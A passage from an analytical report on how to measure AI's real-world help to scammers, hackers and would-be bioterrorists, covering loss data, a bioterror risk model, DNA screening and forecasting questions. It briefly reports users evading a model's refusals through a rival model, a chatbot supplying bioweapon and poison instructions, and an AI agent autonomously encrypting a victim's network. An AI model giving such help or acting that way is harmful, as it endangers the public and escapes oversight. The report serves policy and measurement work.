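| Number that visibly buy AI | 40 | 60 |

The 100 buyers average $3.2 million and the 900 others average $700,000, almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found.

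Two figures in the testimony strongly suggest that the size of the scam operation matters in the real data too. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A package of fake web pages is unlikely to multiply a criminal's income by 688. The difference probably reflects how big the buyers are, and Chainalysis used much the same method for AI.

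Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 per transfer for the AI group and $133 for the rest. This is rough, since it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI group received many more payments of about the same size. An operation with more staff would show that pattern, and so would one whose staff used AI to handle more victims each. There is little sign here that AI persuaded people to send larger sums.

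Another flaw could make the comparison understate AI's effect. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which a blockchain doesn't show. The comparison group therefore includes AI users, and if AI helps them, the measured gap is smaller than it should be. The true effect could be zero or more than 4.5-fold.

A better test would follow the same operation before and after its first payment to an AI vendor and compare it with operations of similar size and growth that didn't buy. If buyers went from $10,000 a day to $15,000 while the others went from $10,000 to $13,000, the tool's apparent effect would be about 15% (15 ÷ 13), not the 50% by which the buyers grew. Analysts would also need to check the months before the purchase, because a gang may buy AI when it is already expanding. Blockchains record the time of every payment, so Chainalysis could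 attempt this with the kind of data it already holds. It sells tracing services to governments and banks, which is a reason for outside researchers to choose the method before anyone sees the result.

Secondary accounts have exaggerated the finding further. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in the automated incident monitor, attributes a 1,400% increase in impersonation cases and $14 billion in losses to scammers' use of AI. In the testimony, the 1,400% figure covers all impersonation scams, and the $14 billion covers all cryptocurrency scams.

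### More AI and a lower total

According to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), AI-enabled scam activity rose by roughly 500% in a year, which would be a sixfold increase, but the total money flowing into crypto fraud fell from $38 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

Both can be true. If AI-enabled scams took 2% of the money in 2024, they took about $0.8 billion. If that rose sixfold to $4.6 billion while takings from other scams fell from $37.2 billion to $30.4 billion, the total would still fall to $35 billion. When existing scammers switch to AI, their takings move from one category to the other, so rapid adoption needn't add any victims. "Activity" could also mean reports or websites, neither of which measures money. TRM Labs has since published an index of criminals' AI adoption, which rose from 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. It combines how common AI is, how many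 stages of a crime involve it and how advanced the use is, so it too could rise while takings fell.

The drop in the total is doubtful, because investigators keep finding scam wallets for years. Chainalysis first put all illicit crypto payments in 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later (*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, 2025). When TRM Labs compared 2025 with 2024, investigators had had twelve more months to find wallets used in 2024. Raising the 2025 total by 9% would erase the drop, and TRM Labs expects its figures to rise.

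Measured growth in Chainalysis' scam totals depends heavily on which versions are compared. Chainalysis first reported $9.9 billion for 2024 and later revised it to $12 billion, according to ForkLog. By January 2026 it had counted $14 billion for 2025 and expected that total to exceed $17 billion. The first figure for 2025 is 41% higher than the first figure for 2024, but 17% higher than the revised one. A bet on this series should compare figures published equally long after the years they cover.

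The two companies disagree on whether the total rose or fell in 2025. Chainalysis calls it a record year, while TRM Labs puts it below 2024, so a reader who saw only one of the totals would overestimate how much is known. The difference is partly in what they count, because $12 billion of TRM Labs' $35 billion comes from community complaints that it has not verified.

Cryptocurrency prices distort fraud loss figures less than they used to. If victims send the same amount of bitcoin after its price doubles, the dollar value of their payments doubles. But TRM Labs found that stablecoins, whose value is usually tied to the dollar, made up 84% of verified fraud payments in 2025, up from about 70% in 2024. Prices still affect losses indirectly, because a rising market makes fake crypto investments sound more plausible.

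Enforcement can raise or lower the measured totals. In October 2025, the US and British governments imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, which they accused of running scam compounds in Cambodia. Payments into HuiOne Pay, a service that moved much of the scammers' money, fell from a peak of $4.7 billion in July to about $100 million in December. Some of that money will have gone to rival services that analysts had not yet identified, which would lower the measured total even though victims still lost the money.

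Warning victims can increase complaints while lowering the average reported loss. The FBI contacts people during crypto investment scams, and in 2025 it notified 3,780 of them, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. A notified victim may file a complaint they would never have filed otherwise, and will report a smaller loss because the scam stopped early. This matches the national pattern, in which complaints about these scams rose 48% and losses rose 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. But complaints rose by about 20,000, far more than the notifications could explain. The data would also fit scammers reaching more people and taking less from each, as people who think AI increases the scale of fraud would expect.

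### Scam workers' holidays

In "pig butchering" scams, someone befriends the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Since about 2022, payments to these scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day public holiday for Chinese New Year. In her testimony, Burns Koven uses the drop to show that people in East and Southeast Asia run much of the business. The drop could also be a better indicator than any of the totals.

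The drop also indicates that the business still depended on people being at work. If AI agents took over the conversations with victims, the scams could continue through the holiday and the dip should shrink. An analyst could measure the dip as the percentage by which daily payments fall below those in the surrounding weeks. Payments discovered late would change that percentage little, because they add to the totals for both the holiday week and the surrounding weeks, and criminals have no reason to fake the dip.

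Measuring the holiday dip would miss some of the help AI gives scammers. The dip would persist if AI handled every conversation but the managers and money launderers still took the week off. It could also shrink even without AI, if gangs hired staff who don't celebrate the holiday. Still, it tests whether AI is replacing scammers' labour, which loss totals cannot do because a gang could replace its staff with equally persuasive AI without changing how much victims lose.

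### Ransoms and insurance claims

Official loss data are weakest for attacks on companies. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025. TRM Labs traced $150 million in payments to a single ransomware group, Akira, that year. Akira has victims in many countries, but much of the gap must come from victims who didn't report to the FBI or reported without stating a loss. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a law firm that paid $19 million in 2026, more than half the FBI's total for 2025. It adds that ransom payments don't include lost business, legal fees or recovery costs.

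Traced payments are more informative. TRM Labs reports that total ransom payments were flat or slightly down in 2025, although the number of active groups grew by 21% and gangs named many more victims on their websites. More attacks without more revenue suggest that victims have become better at refusing to pay or at recovering their data. Skill at intrusion also isn't enough to collect a ransom. In July 2026, an AI agent known as JadePuffer broke into a network and encrypted its data without human direction, but the operation gave the victim no reliable way to pay.

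Insurance claims could supply part of what the FBI's complaint data lacks. A company that wants compensation has to document its loss, and the insurer has a financial reason to check. Insurers also know how many customers they have, so they can calculate claims per 1,000 customers, whereas the FBI doesn't know how many people might have complained. Some claims follow a forensic investigation, which could record any evidence that the attacker used AI.

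Trends in insurance claims are hard to interpret because insurers change whom they cover. If an insurer starts to require a second login check and turns away companies that lack one, its claims per customer can fall even if attackers improve. Losses below the excess, the part a customer must pay, never become claims, and a large claim can take years to settle. A usable measure would track a fixed group of customers whose cover and excess stay the same. Insurers keep this data private and publish selected figures, often in reports that also advertise their security services.

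### Estimates of all cybercrime damage

The best-known estimate of cybercrime losses is of little use for measuring AI's effect. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the company's prediction that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 500 times the losses reported to the FBI. The total includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are all hard to price. The company says it has been "compounding upward" from earlier figures, and the increase from $6 trillion in 2021 to $10.5 trillion in 2025 works out to 15% a year. An estimate calculated this way would be the same whether or not criminals had AI.

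Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, aimed to provide a sounder baseline and to work out how much uplift would add $1 billion or $10 billion in damage. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, because companies and governments want to set danger thresholds for AI in terms of harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* says that nobody can judge whether the threshold should be a 10% increase or a doubling without knowing the scale of cybercrime today.

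The percentage increase that a damage threshold represents depends on how much damage cybercrime already does. An extra $10 billion a year from AI would be a 10% increase if the current total is $100 billion, but only 0.1% if it is $10 trillion, which would be too small to detect with any existing data. Even a 10% increase would be hard to detect, because the FBI's total for reported losses has grown by between 21% and 64% in each of the past five years, and nobody has fully separated the reasons.

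The figures also arrive late. The FBI published its 2025 report in April 2026, so a loss from January 2025 took about 15 months to appear. The next report, due in spring 2027, will allow the first year-on-year comparison of losses labelled as AI-related. Growing publicity and victims' own use of chatbots should push those losses up whatever criminals do. If the labelled losses are 85% likely to double with real uplift and 70% likely to double without it, a doubling has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a sceptic who gave real uplift a 10% chance should raise that to 12%.

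## Real-world signals of biological misuse

Biological misuse has no data series comparable to the loss totals for fraud and cybercrime. Attacks that start epidemics would be very rare even if AI made them several times more likely, so waiting for one wouldn't settle the dispute in time to be useful.

### What quiet years show

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

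Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. The institute then helped test OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025. Experts who stood by their answers should have immediately changed their estimates to 1.5%. But the Active Site trial found that models from about the same period gave novices no significant benefit, so an expert could also conclude that the troubleshooting test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

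Suppose one person believes that the annual risk is now 1.5% and another believes that it is still 0.3%. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the first person is right and 99.7% if the second is. For ten quiet years, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.985 ÷ 0.997)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Someone who was 80% sure of the higher figure should still be 78% sure after a decade without an epidemic. Ten-to-one evidence for the lower figure would require about 190 epidemic-free years.

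This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and doesn't depend on what happened in other years. Both assumptions are probably wrong, and more realistic ones make quiet years even less informative. If AI raised the risk steadily from 0.3% to 1.5% over the decade, the ratio would be 0.94. If attacks come in clusters because attackers imitate one another, long quiet periods become more likely at any given average risk.

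AI could be giving would-be attackers a great deal of help while other barriers prevent any epidemics. The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a virus. The median expert put the annual risk there at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Ten years without an epidemic would be 0.99 times as likely at an annual risk of 0.4% as at 0.3%, so such a record would hardly help to tell the two apart.

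Even an epidemic would not settle whether AI gives attackers real help. An epidemic in a given year is five times as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3%, so a sceptic who gave the higher figure a 10% chance should raise that to about 36% after one occurs. Investigators might learn much more by finding out how the attackers had worked, but they would first have to establish that somebody had caused the outbreak. Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a virus already in circulation would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

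### Which assumptions drive the risk

Breaking the risk into steps helps identify earlier signals. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups that cause an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people. It estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic.

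Righetti then estimates how the risk would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams that had only the internet. If AI passed both tests, the estimated annual risk would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

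The table gives the main inputs, with arrows where AI changes them. The last row multiplies the others together.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would avoid being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
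| Share of attacks that start an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual risk from this group | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals are correct only if the row shows the share who succeed. The groups add up to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulations, which use ranges instead of single numbers.

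Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter. If only the graduates' ability rises, from 1% to 11%, the total risk goes from 0.16% to 0.47%. If the ability of all three groups rises, it reaches 0.69%. The rest of the increase, to 1.14%, comes from assuming that graduates and other people become twice as willing to try once they think they can succeed. Laboratory trials can't measure this change in motivation, which accounts for nearly half the added risk.

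Help with planning doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that this help makes attackers more likely to succeed, but that the newly capable people are less able to begin with, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is weaker support than if they had worked independently. Righetti's estimate of the risk with AI is also very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

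In this model, attempts would give a faster signal than epidemics. Righetti applies the rates of trying only to people who could succeed. If everyone else tried at the same rates, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI and 5.2 with it, or roughly 1,600 attempts per epidemic without AI and 460 with it. Over three years, we would expect about 8 attempts without AI and 16 with it. A count of 16 would be about 23 times as likely with AI as without it, and a count of 8 about a tenth as likely. An observer who could see every attempt would therefore learn more in three years than from two centuries without an epidemic, but outsiders see only a small part of this activity.

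### Prosecutions and foiled plots

Court cases are the most public source. Charges are usually public, and a trial can reveal what the defendant searched for, bought and made. But prosecutors decide what to include, and they often have no reason to mention AI. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports a federal indictment for possessing ricin, a charge that doesn't require prosecutors to show how the man learned about it.

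Other cases mention AI but have little to do with biological weapons. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) describes a civil suit in which a man alleges that the chatbot gave his estranged wife step-by-step advice. No court has tested the claim yet, and even if true, it concerns an attempt on one person's life. A tally of "AI-assisted biological plots" could easily include the case by mistake.

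Public cases are rare. Righetti found about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti the true number of people intending to use ricin was above ten a year, more than 30 times the public figure. Local police have no general duty to report an ideologically motivated plot they stop on their own, and the authorities may keep a case secret.

Public cases are so rare that a real increase would take a long time to detect. If the rate doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 cases a year, it would take 20 years, with about 12 cases instead of 6, for the likelihood ratio of a doubling over no change to reach 10. If officials could see ten cases a year, a doubling to 20 would give a ratio of almost 50 after one year.

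That calculation unrealistically assumes that only AI could cause the increase. Terrorism comes in waves, and Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, before useful chatbots existed. Publicity about AI and biological weapons might itself inspire imitators.

A plotter's use of a chatbot is also becoming weaker evidence that the chatbot helped. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* mentions a study that found terrorist groups already using every major chatbot. As AI replaces search engines, most plotters will consult it whether or not it helps them. Records of how far each plotter got and what training they had would be more revealing. If people with no laboratory background began producing working material much more often than in the past, that would be strong evidence that something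 had changed, even if the court papers never mentioned AI.

### Flagged orders for synthetic DNA

People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually need DNA, and the simplest way to get it is to order it from a company. Many suppliers check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A suspicious order could therefore be a leading indicator, because it would come well before any attack.

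Until recently, US gene synthesis suppliers had wide discretion over how to handle worrying orders. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, explained that official guidance suggested refusing such orders and reporting them to the FBI, but that no law required any action. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026) noted that the large suppliers were nevertheless already screening orders and keeping records voluntarily.

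On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The government's standards agency, NIST, will verify the screening systems, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

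The FBI will then hold much better data than anyone has now, but NTI mentions no plan to publish totals. The public has no reliable figure for how often suspicious orders occur. The number of flagged orders would be a poor measure of misuse anyway, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with suppliers, finds that ambiguous orders need review by skilled staff. Suppose a million orders produce 2,000 flags, reviewers clear all but 20, and one of those 20 customers intends harm. A 10% rise in flags would add 200 flagged orders, enough to hide any plausible change in the number of dangerous customers.

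The number of flagged orders will almost certainly rise, whatever attackers do. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If the share of orders that suppliers screen rose from 40% to 80%, flags would double with the same customers. A longer list of dangerous sequences would have a similar effect. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, so counts there will probably rise for the same reasons.

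AI could also reduce the number of flagged orders. NSCEB expected screening to catch mainly accidental orders and unsophisticated actors. AI might help the unsophisticated actors most, and Righetti's definition of planning help includes getting around DNA screening. If AI taught them to avoid suspicion, flagged orders would fall as the danger grew, so a low count is poor evidence for the sceptics.

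NIST could remove some of these confounds by running one fixed version of its screening software on every year's orders from a fixed group of suppliers and reporting flags per million orders. Certified suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, but this would work only if the records include the sequences. The most useful figure would be the number of flags still unresolved after human review. NIST would have to exclude the fake orders it plans to use for testing suppliers, or they could look like a rise in attempted misuse.

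Biological material also reaches people across borders. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, finds that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Until they have one, seizure counts will reveal little about how many seizures involved dangerous material.

### Accounts that AI developers report

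AI developers can see people's questions before anyone orders DNA or commits a crime, so their records may provide the earliest warning. Developers also control what the public learns from those records. Anthropic's September 2026 report included five biological cases, and the company believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

The cases concern working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One group used a service that hid its users' locations, and later sent a competitor's model questions that Claude had refused to answer. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work that could make a virus more dangerous, but Anthropic's filters restricted these exchanges to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.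 In a third case, a more capable model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

These cases are good evidence that scientists in sensitive fields value AI enough to evade restrictions on it, but weak evidence about whether AI helps the novices in Righetti's model, because trained virologists with a laboratory could already do much of this work. Anthropic says the cases don't show that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

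Anthropic's count of biological cases, like its count of banned accounts, depends on how hard the company looks for them. In one 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the accounts were also banned for breaking the company's regional restrictions, so a count based on the official reason for each ban could miss them.

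Stricter filters could lower a company's count of suspicious groups by driving them to other models. If 40 such groups use Claude and 10 use a rival's model, and stricter filters lead 20 to switch, Anthropic's count halves while the total stays at 50. A fall in one company's count therefore doesn't show whether misuse has declined or moved elsewhere.

Signs of biological misuse can stay out of public view, as they did at OpenAI. Its threat reports in 2026 covered topics such as romance scams (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026) and Chinese influence campaigns (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). The public learned only through a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided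 biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts judged some of the answers accurate enough to be dangerous. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

The investigation shows that people asked and that the model sometimes answered, but not that anyone made anything. According to CybersecAsia, it is unclear whether users who made similar requests to other companies' chatbots meant harm or were testing the systems. Publicity makes the number of requests even harder to interpret. If 300 people ask in one year and 3 are serious, news coverage could bring in 300 curious imitators the next year, which would double the number of questions even though only 3 people were still serious.

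Referrals to the police would filter out more idle curiosity, but their number depends on company policy. OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases of all kinds a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, and its lawyers have argued for protecting users' privacy. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a Canadian user whose messages about gun violence OpenAI flagged but did not report, because it saw no imminent and credible plan. The user later killed eight people. A company may well lower its threshold for reporting after such a case, and a jump from 20 referrals to 200 would then reflect the new rule.

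### Whether counts could be published safely

Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle, but some of it is justified. Joshua and colleagues include "strategic ambiguity" in their goals for 2030, meaning that criminals should not be able to work out from published information which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. AI developers have a similar reason to hide how their filters work. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries, agents and techniques, partly because identifying scientists who may be innocent could put them at risk. Righetti left out some of the reasoning about which viruses could cause an epidemic and offered it only to certain decision makers.

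These are good reasons to hide details but much weaker reasons to hide national totals. An attacker who learns that US suppliers referred 60 unresolved orders to the FBI last year still doesn't know which suppliers flagged them, what made them suspicious or how many others went undetected. Joshua and colleagues' own targets are sector-wide percentages, including one for how many suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Checking whether the sector has met those targets will require someone to measure its performance.

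Totals can still leak information when the numbers are small. If the FBI reported one suspicious order in a particular month, the person who placed it might realise that investigators had noticed. If only two suppliers contribute to a total and one publishes its own figure, anyone can work out the other's. An annual count from many suppliers, published a year late, would avoid most of these problems. It could also use bands that double in width, such as 10–19, 20–39 and 40–79. A doubling would then always move the count up one band, but so would a small change across a boundary, such as from 39 to 40.

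AI developers could publish similar figures jointly. The most useful figure would be how many of every million active users they referred to the authorities over suspected biological weapons work, along with the date of any change in the referral rule. An independent auditor could check the numbers without publishing any conversations. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to tell the authorities about dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. Those reports could provide the data for an annual count, but only if the law also required someone to publish one.

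## Forecasting questions already asked and how they resolved

Since at least 2023, forecasters have tried to turn this dispute into yes-or-no questions. Each question has a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance for what counts as a yes. Several questions about major AI-assisted attacks have passed their deadlines and resolved no. Few of the questions could have shown whether AI helped the attacker, whichever way they resolved, so these results give sceptics little support.

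### A state attack on critical infrastructure

The question with the most detailed rules was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The initiative, which has since closed, pooled forecasters' probability estimates. It opened the question on 19 December 2025, and 67 forecasters took part. For the question to resolve yes, an attack that met three conditions had to occur in one of the G20's 19 member countries before 1 July 2026.

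| Condition | What was enough | What did not count |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | A credible report that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or similar | Traditional methods without substantial AI |
| State involvement | A formal assessment by a government or major security company, or the group's presence on an established list of suspected state hackers | Criminals or activists without state ties |
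| Disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million | Pure espionage, blocked attacks, and attacks in other countries, such as Poland |

The question resolved no, and the last pooled forecast was 4%.

The rule on AI involvement was very easy to satisfy. Suppose a state hacking group has been breaking into hospitals with fraudulent emails for ten years. It asks a chatbot to polish the next email, gets in and shuts down a hospital's booking system for three hours. If a news organisation called the attack "AI-assisted", the question would have resolved yes, although the unpolished email might have worked just as well. A yes would therefore have shown that attackers use AI and that an attack did harm, but not that AI made the harm more likely.

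The rules on state involvement and disruption were much stricter together, and they excluded many of the attacks in which uplift should be easiest to see. If a novice had used AI to shut down a power station, the attack would not have counted unless the novice had ties to a state. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, which the question's background text cites, would not have counted because it caused no disruption.

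The question also required someone to attribute the attack to a state before the deadline, and the initiative resolved the question on the day it closed. Misuse reports can appear many months after the events, so an investigator could easily have identified a qualifying attack too late to count.

The 4% forecast is also a poor guide to what forecasters expected at the start, because it dates from the end of the period, when little time remained for an attack. Suppose that in December 2025 someone gave the event a 20% chance if uplift is real and 10% if it is not. The "no" resolution then has a likelihood ratio of 80/90, or about 0.89, which lowers 80% confidence that uplift is real to only 78%. A "yes" would have had a ratio of just 2, because the question's loose rule on AI involvement also allowed attacks that didn't need AI's help.

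### Major attacks that used language models

Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, asked a broader question that also covered criminals. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) drew 132 forecasters and had a deadline of the end of 2024. To count, an attack had to use a large language model (LLM) "in some important way" and also kill someone, cause $10 million of damage, or stop a medical facility, government facility or company worth $100 million from carrying out its basic functions. The final forecast was 0.4%, and the question resolved no.

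The question's thresholds for harm are clear, but the word "important" is vague. Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, ran a copy titled *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. A commenter there asked whether mass phishing would count if a small team could not reasonably have written all the emails. This case tests the wording well because AI increases the campaign's scale, which is a form of uplift, even if every email is ordinary.

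Metaculus also ran the question with an earlier deadline of 30 September 2024. That version drew 32 forecasters, had a community forecast of 35%, and also resolved no. Any attack that met the earlier deadline would also have met the later one, so nobody could consistently hold both forecasts at the same time. The 0.4% was the figure after 15 months without a qualifying attack, while the 35% probably reflects older forecasts that people had not updated. Anyone who quotes a crowd forecast as evidence of what people believed should therefore give its date.

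Two further Metaculus questions depended on what people said about an attack. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required that people "widely" attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It had 84 forecasters and a final forecast of 0.5%, and it resolved no. The same users' companion question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, used the same standard and had a community forecast of 5% from 63 people. Manifold's copy of the theft question also resolved no. Because a careful thief hides both the theft and the tools, the theft question was likely to resolve no even if AI had helped greatly.

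Small changes in wording go with very different forecasts. A page for one Manifold market, *By 2025, a large scale hacking attack relies heavily on LLM hacking*, shows prices for three similar events with the same deadline:

| Event before 2025 | Market price |
|---|---|
| A language model does most of the technical work in hacking that costs the targets over $10 million | 16% |
| A major cyberattack uses a language model in some important way | 30% |
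| Phishing aimed at particular people, with a language model's help, does at least $1 million of damage | 68% |

One person could believe all three prices without contradiction. A sceptic who wants to win a bet would do best to propose the first event, and a believer the third, but neither would learn much about the other's view of AI.

### Disputes over wording

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that prediction markets have a slang word for people who make an otherwise good prediction but lose on a technicality. Questions about uplift are especially prone to such losses because their wording is vague and data is missing.

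Reasonable people could disagree about how to resolve Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, a market on plans for obtaining pandemic agents. It was to resolve yes if a study similar to the early RAND and OpenAI trials found "far easier access" for people with a language model, and no if a study found "little change" from those trials' conclusions. A modest benefit fits neither description. One commenter suggested that any statistically significant advantage should be enough for a yes, but significance depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect.

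The same commenter cited OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, in which the model's answers to questions about biological threats beat experts' answers for accuracy 72% of the time. Those tests measured the model working alone, not uplift. The market's creator had named two people whose opinions would help settle an ambiguous result. In April 2025 the price was 63%, but it is hard to tell how much of the remaining doubt was about AI rather than the resolution rules.

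In *UK Ransomware forecasts* (2025), the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, asked whether any AI model would solve 30% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by the end of August 2025. One forecaster saw a 95% chance that a model capable of this would exist by then, but only a 45% chance that the question would resolve yes, because the people who ran the Cybench leaderboard might not update it.

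The centre also asked about a week-long outage of critical infrastructure. Forecasters looked back at six serious attacks since 2017 to estimate how often such outages happen, but disagreed on whether all six or only four would have counted. One forecaster asked what source would be used to resolve the question, since the National Cyber Security Centre had published no downtime figures.

The Swift Centre's main forecast had a clearer source, but its result could provide almost no evidence about AI's effect. The central estimate for ransomware attacks reported to the agency was 341 for the year to August 2025, rising to 353 if an AI model passed the Cybench milestone. Forecasters gave the milestone a 39% chance, which implies an estimate of about 333 without it. Their ranges were so wide that a count of exactly 353 would be only about 1.06 times as likely with the milestone as without it.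 The test was weak partly because two-thirds of the year had already passed.

A forecasting question about the agency's next annual review would have resolved as no change if it asked about total incidents, but as a surge if it asked about serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports that 429 incidents needed the agency's support, of which 204 were "nationally significant", up from 89 a year earlier. The total number of incidents was about the same as in the previous year, according to CPO Magazine (2025).

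A clearly worded question can still be uninformative. *State of AI*, an annual report, predicted in 2025 that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations. Its follow-up, *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, explains that a scheduled debate does not count, and that the 2025 espionage campaign led to congressional letters and briefings but no emergency session. Outsiders can easily check whether an emergency session takes place, but the decision to hold one depends at least as much on diplomacy as on what AI did for the attacker.

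### Questions still open

Several open questions about AI and harm don't measure whether AI helps attackers or fraudsters. Metaculus has questions about deaths and damage from AI malfunctions, which are accidents, and about whether an attack on AI systems, rather than one using AI, will cause a large US power blackout before 2028. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% in April 2025. The break-ins by AI models during security tests in 2026 seem to fit that description, but no criminal gained anything from them.

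It is easier to write forecasting questions about AI capability than about criminal success. Manifold's *Stephen Casper* (2026) concerns whether a system with hacking abilities comparable to Anthropic's Mythos will be widely available by 31 December 2026. In June, traders put the probability at 90%. A yes would support the weakest claim about uplift, that models can do the task, but would not show whether attackers find more victims.

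By contrast, Manifold's *Will an individual-directed ransomware campaign materially harm 100k people* (2026), which runs until April 2027, measures only harm. The market was inspired by the fear that AI will let criminals extort ordinary people on a huge scale, but its rules don't mention AI, which avoids arguments about whether AI took part. A trader soon pointed out that WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, might have satisfied the original rules. If an attack from before modern AI would count, a yes resolution is weak evidence that AI made the difference.

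The creator then restricted the count to people targeted in their personal capacity, which excludes WannaCry. The creator also wished they had set the threshold closer to one million people, but thought this too large a change to make after trading had begun. In April 2026 the price was 33%, with only 12 traders.

The market closest to a question about uplift is Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A yes requires an AI system that makes non-experts "significantly better" at sophisticated cyberattacks, at developing biological or nuclear weapons, or at causing other severe harm. A model that works only as a slightly better search engine does not count. Non-experts are the right people to consider and a search engine is the right comparison, but success at hacking alone would produce a yes that readers could mistake for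 evidence about biology. The market also relies mainly on AI developers' own reports, which lets interested parties influence the result. Only four traders had taken part when the probability was 75% for January 2027 and 87% for January 2030.

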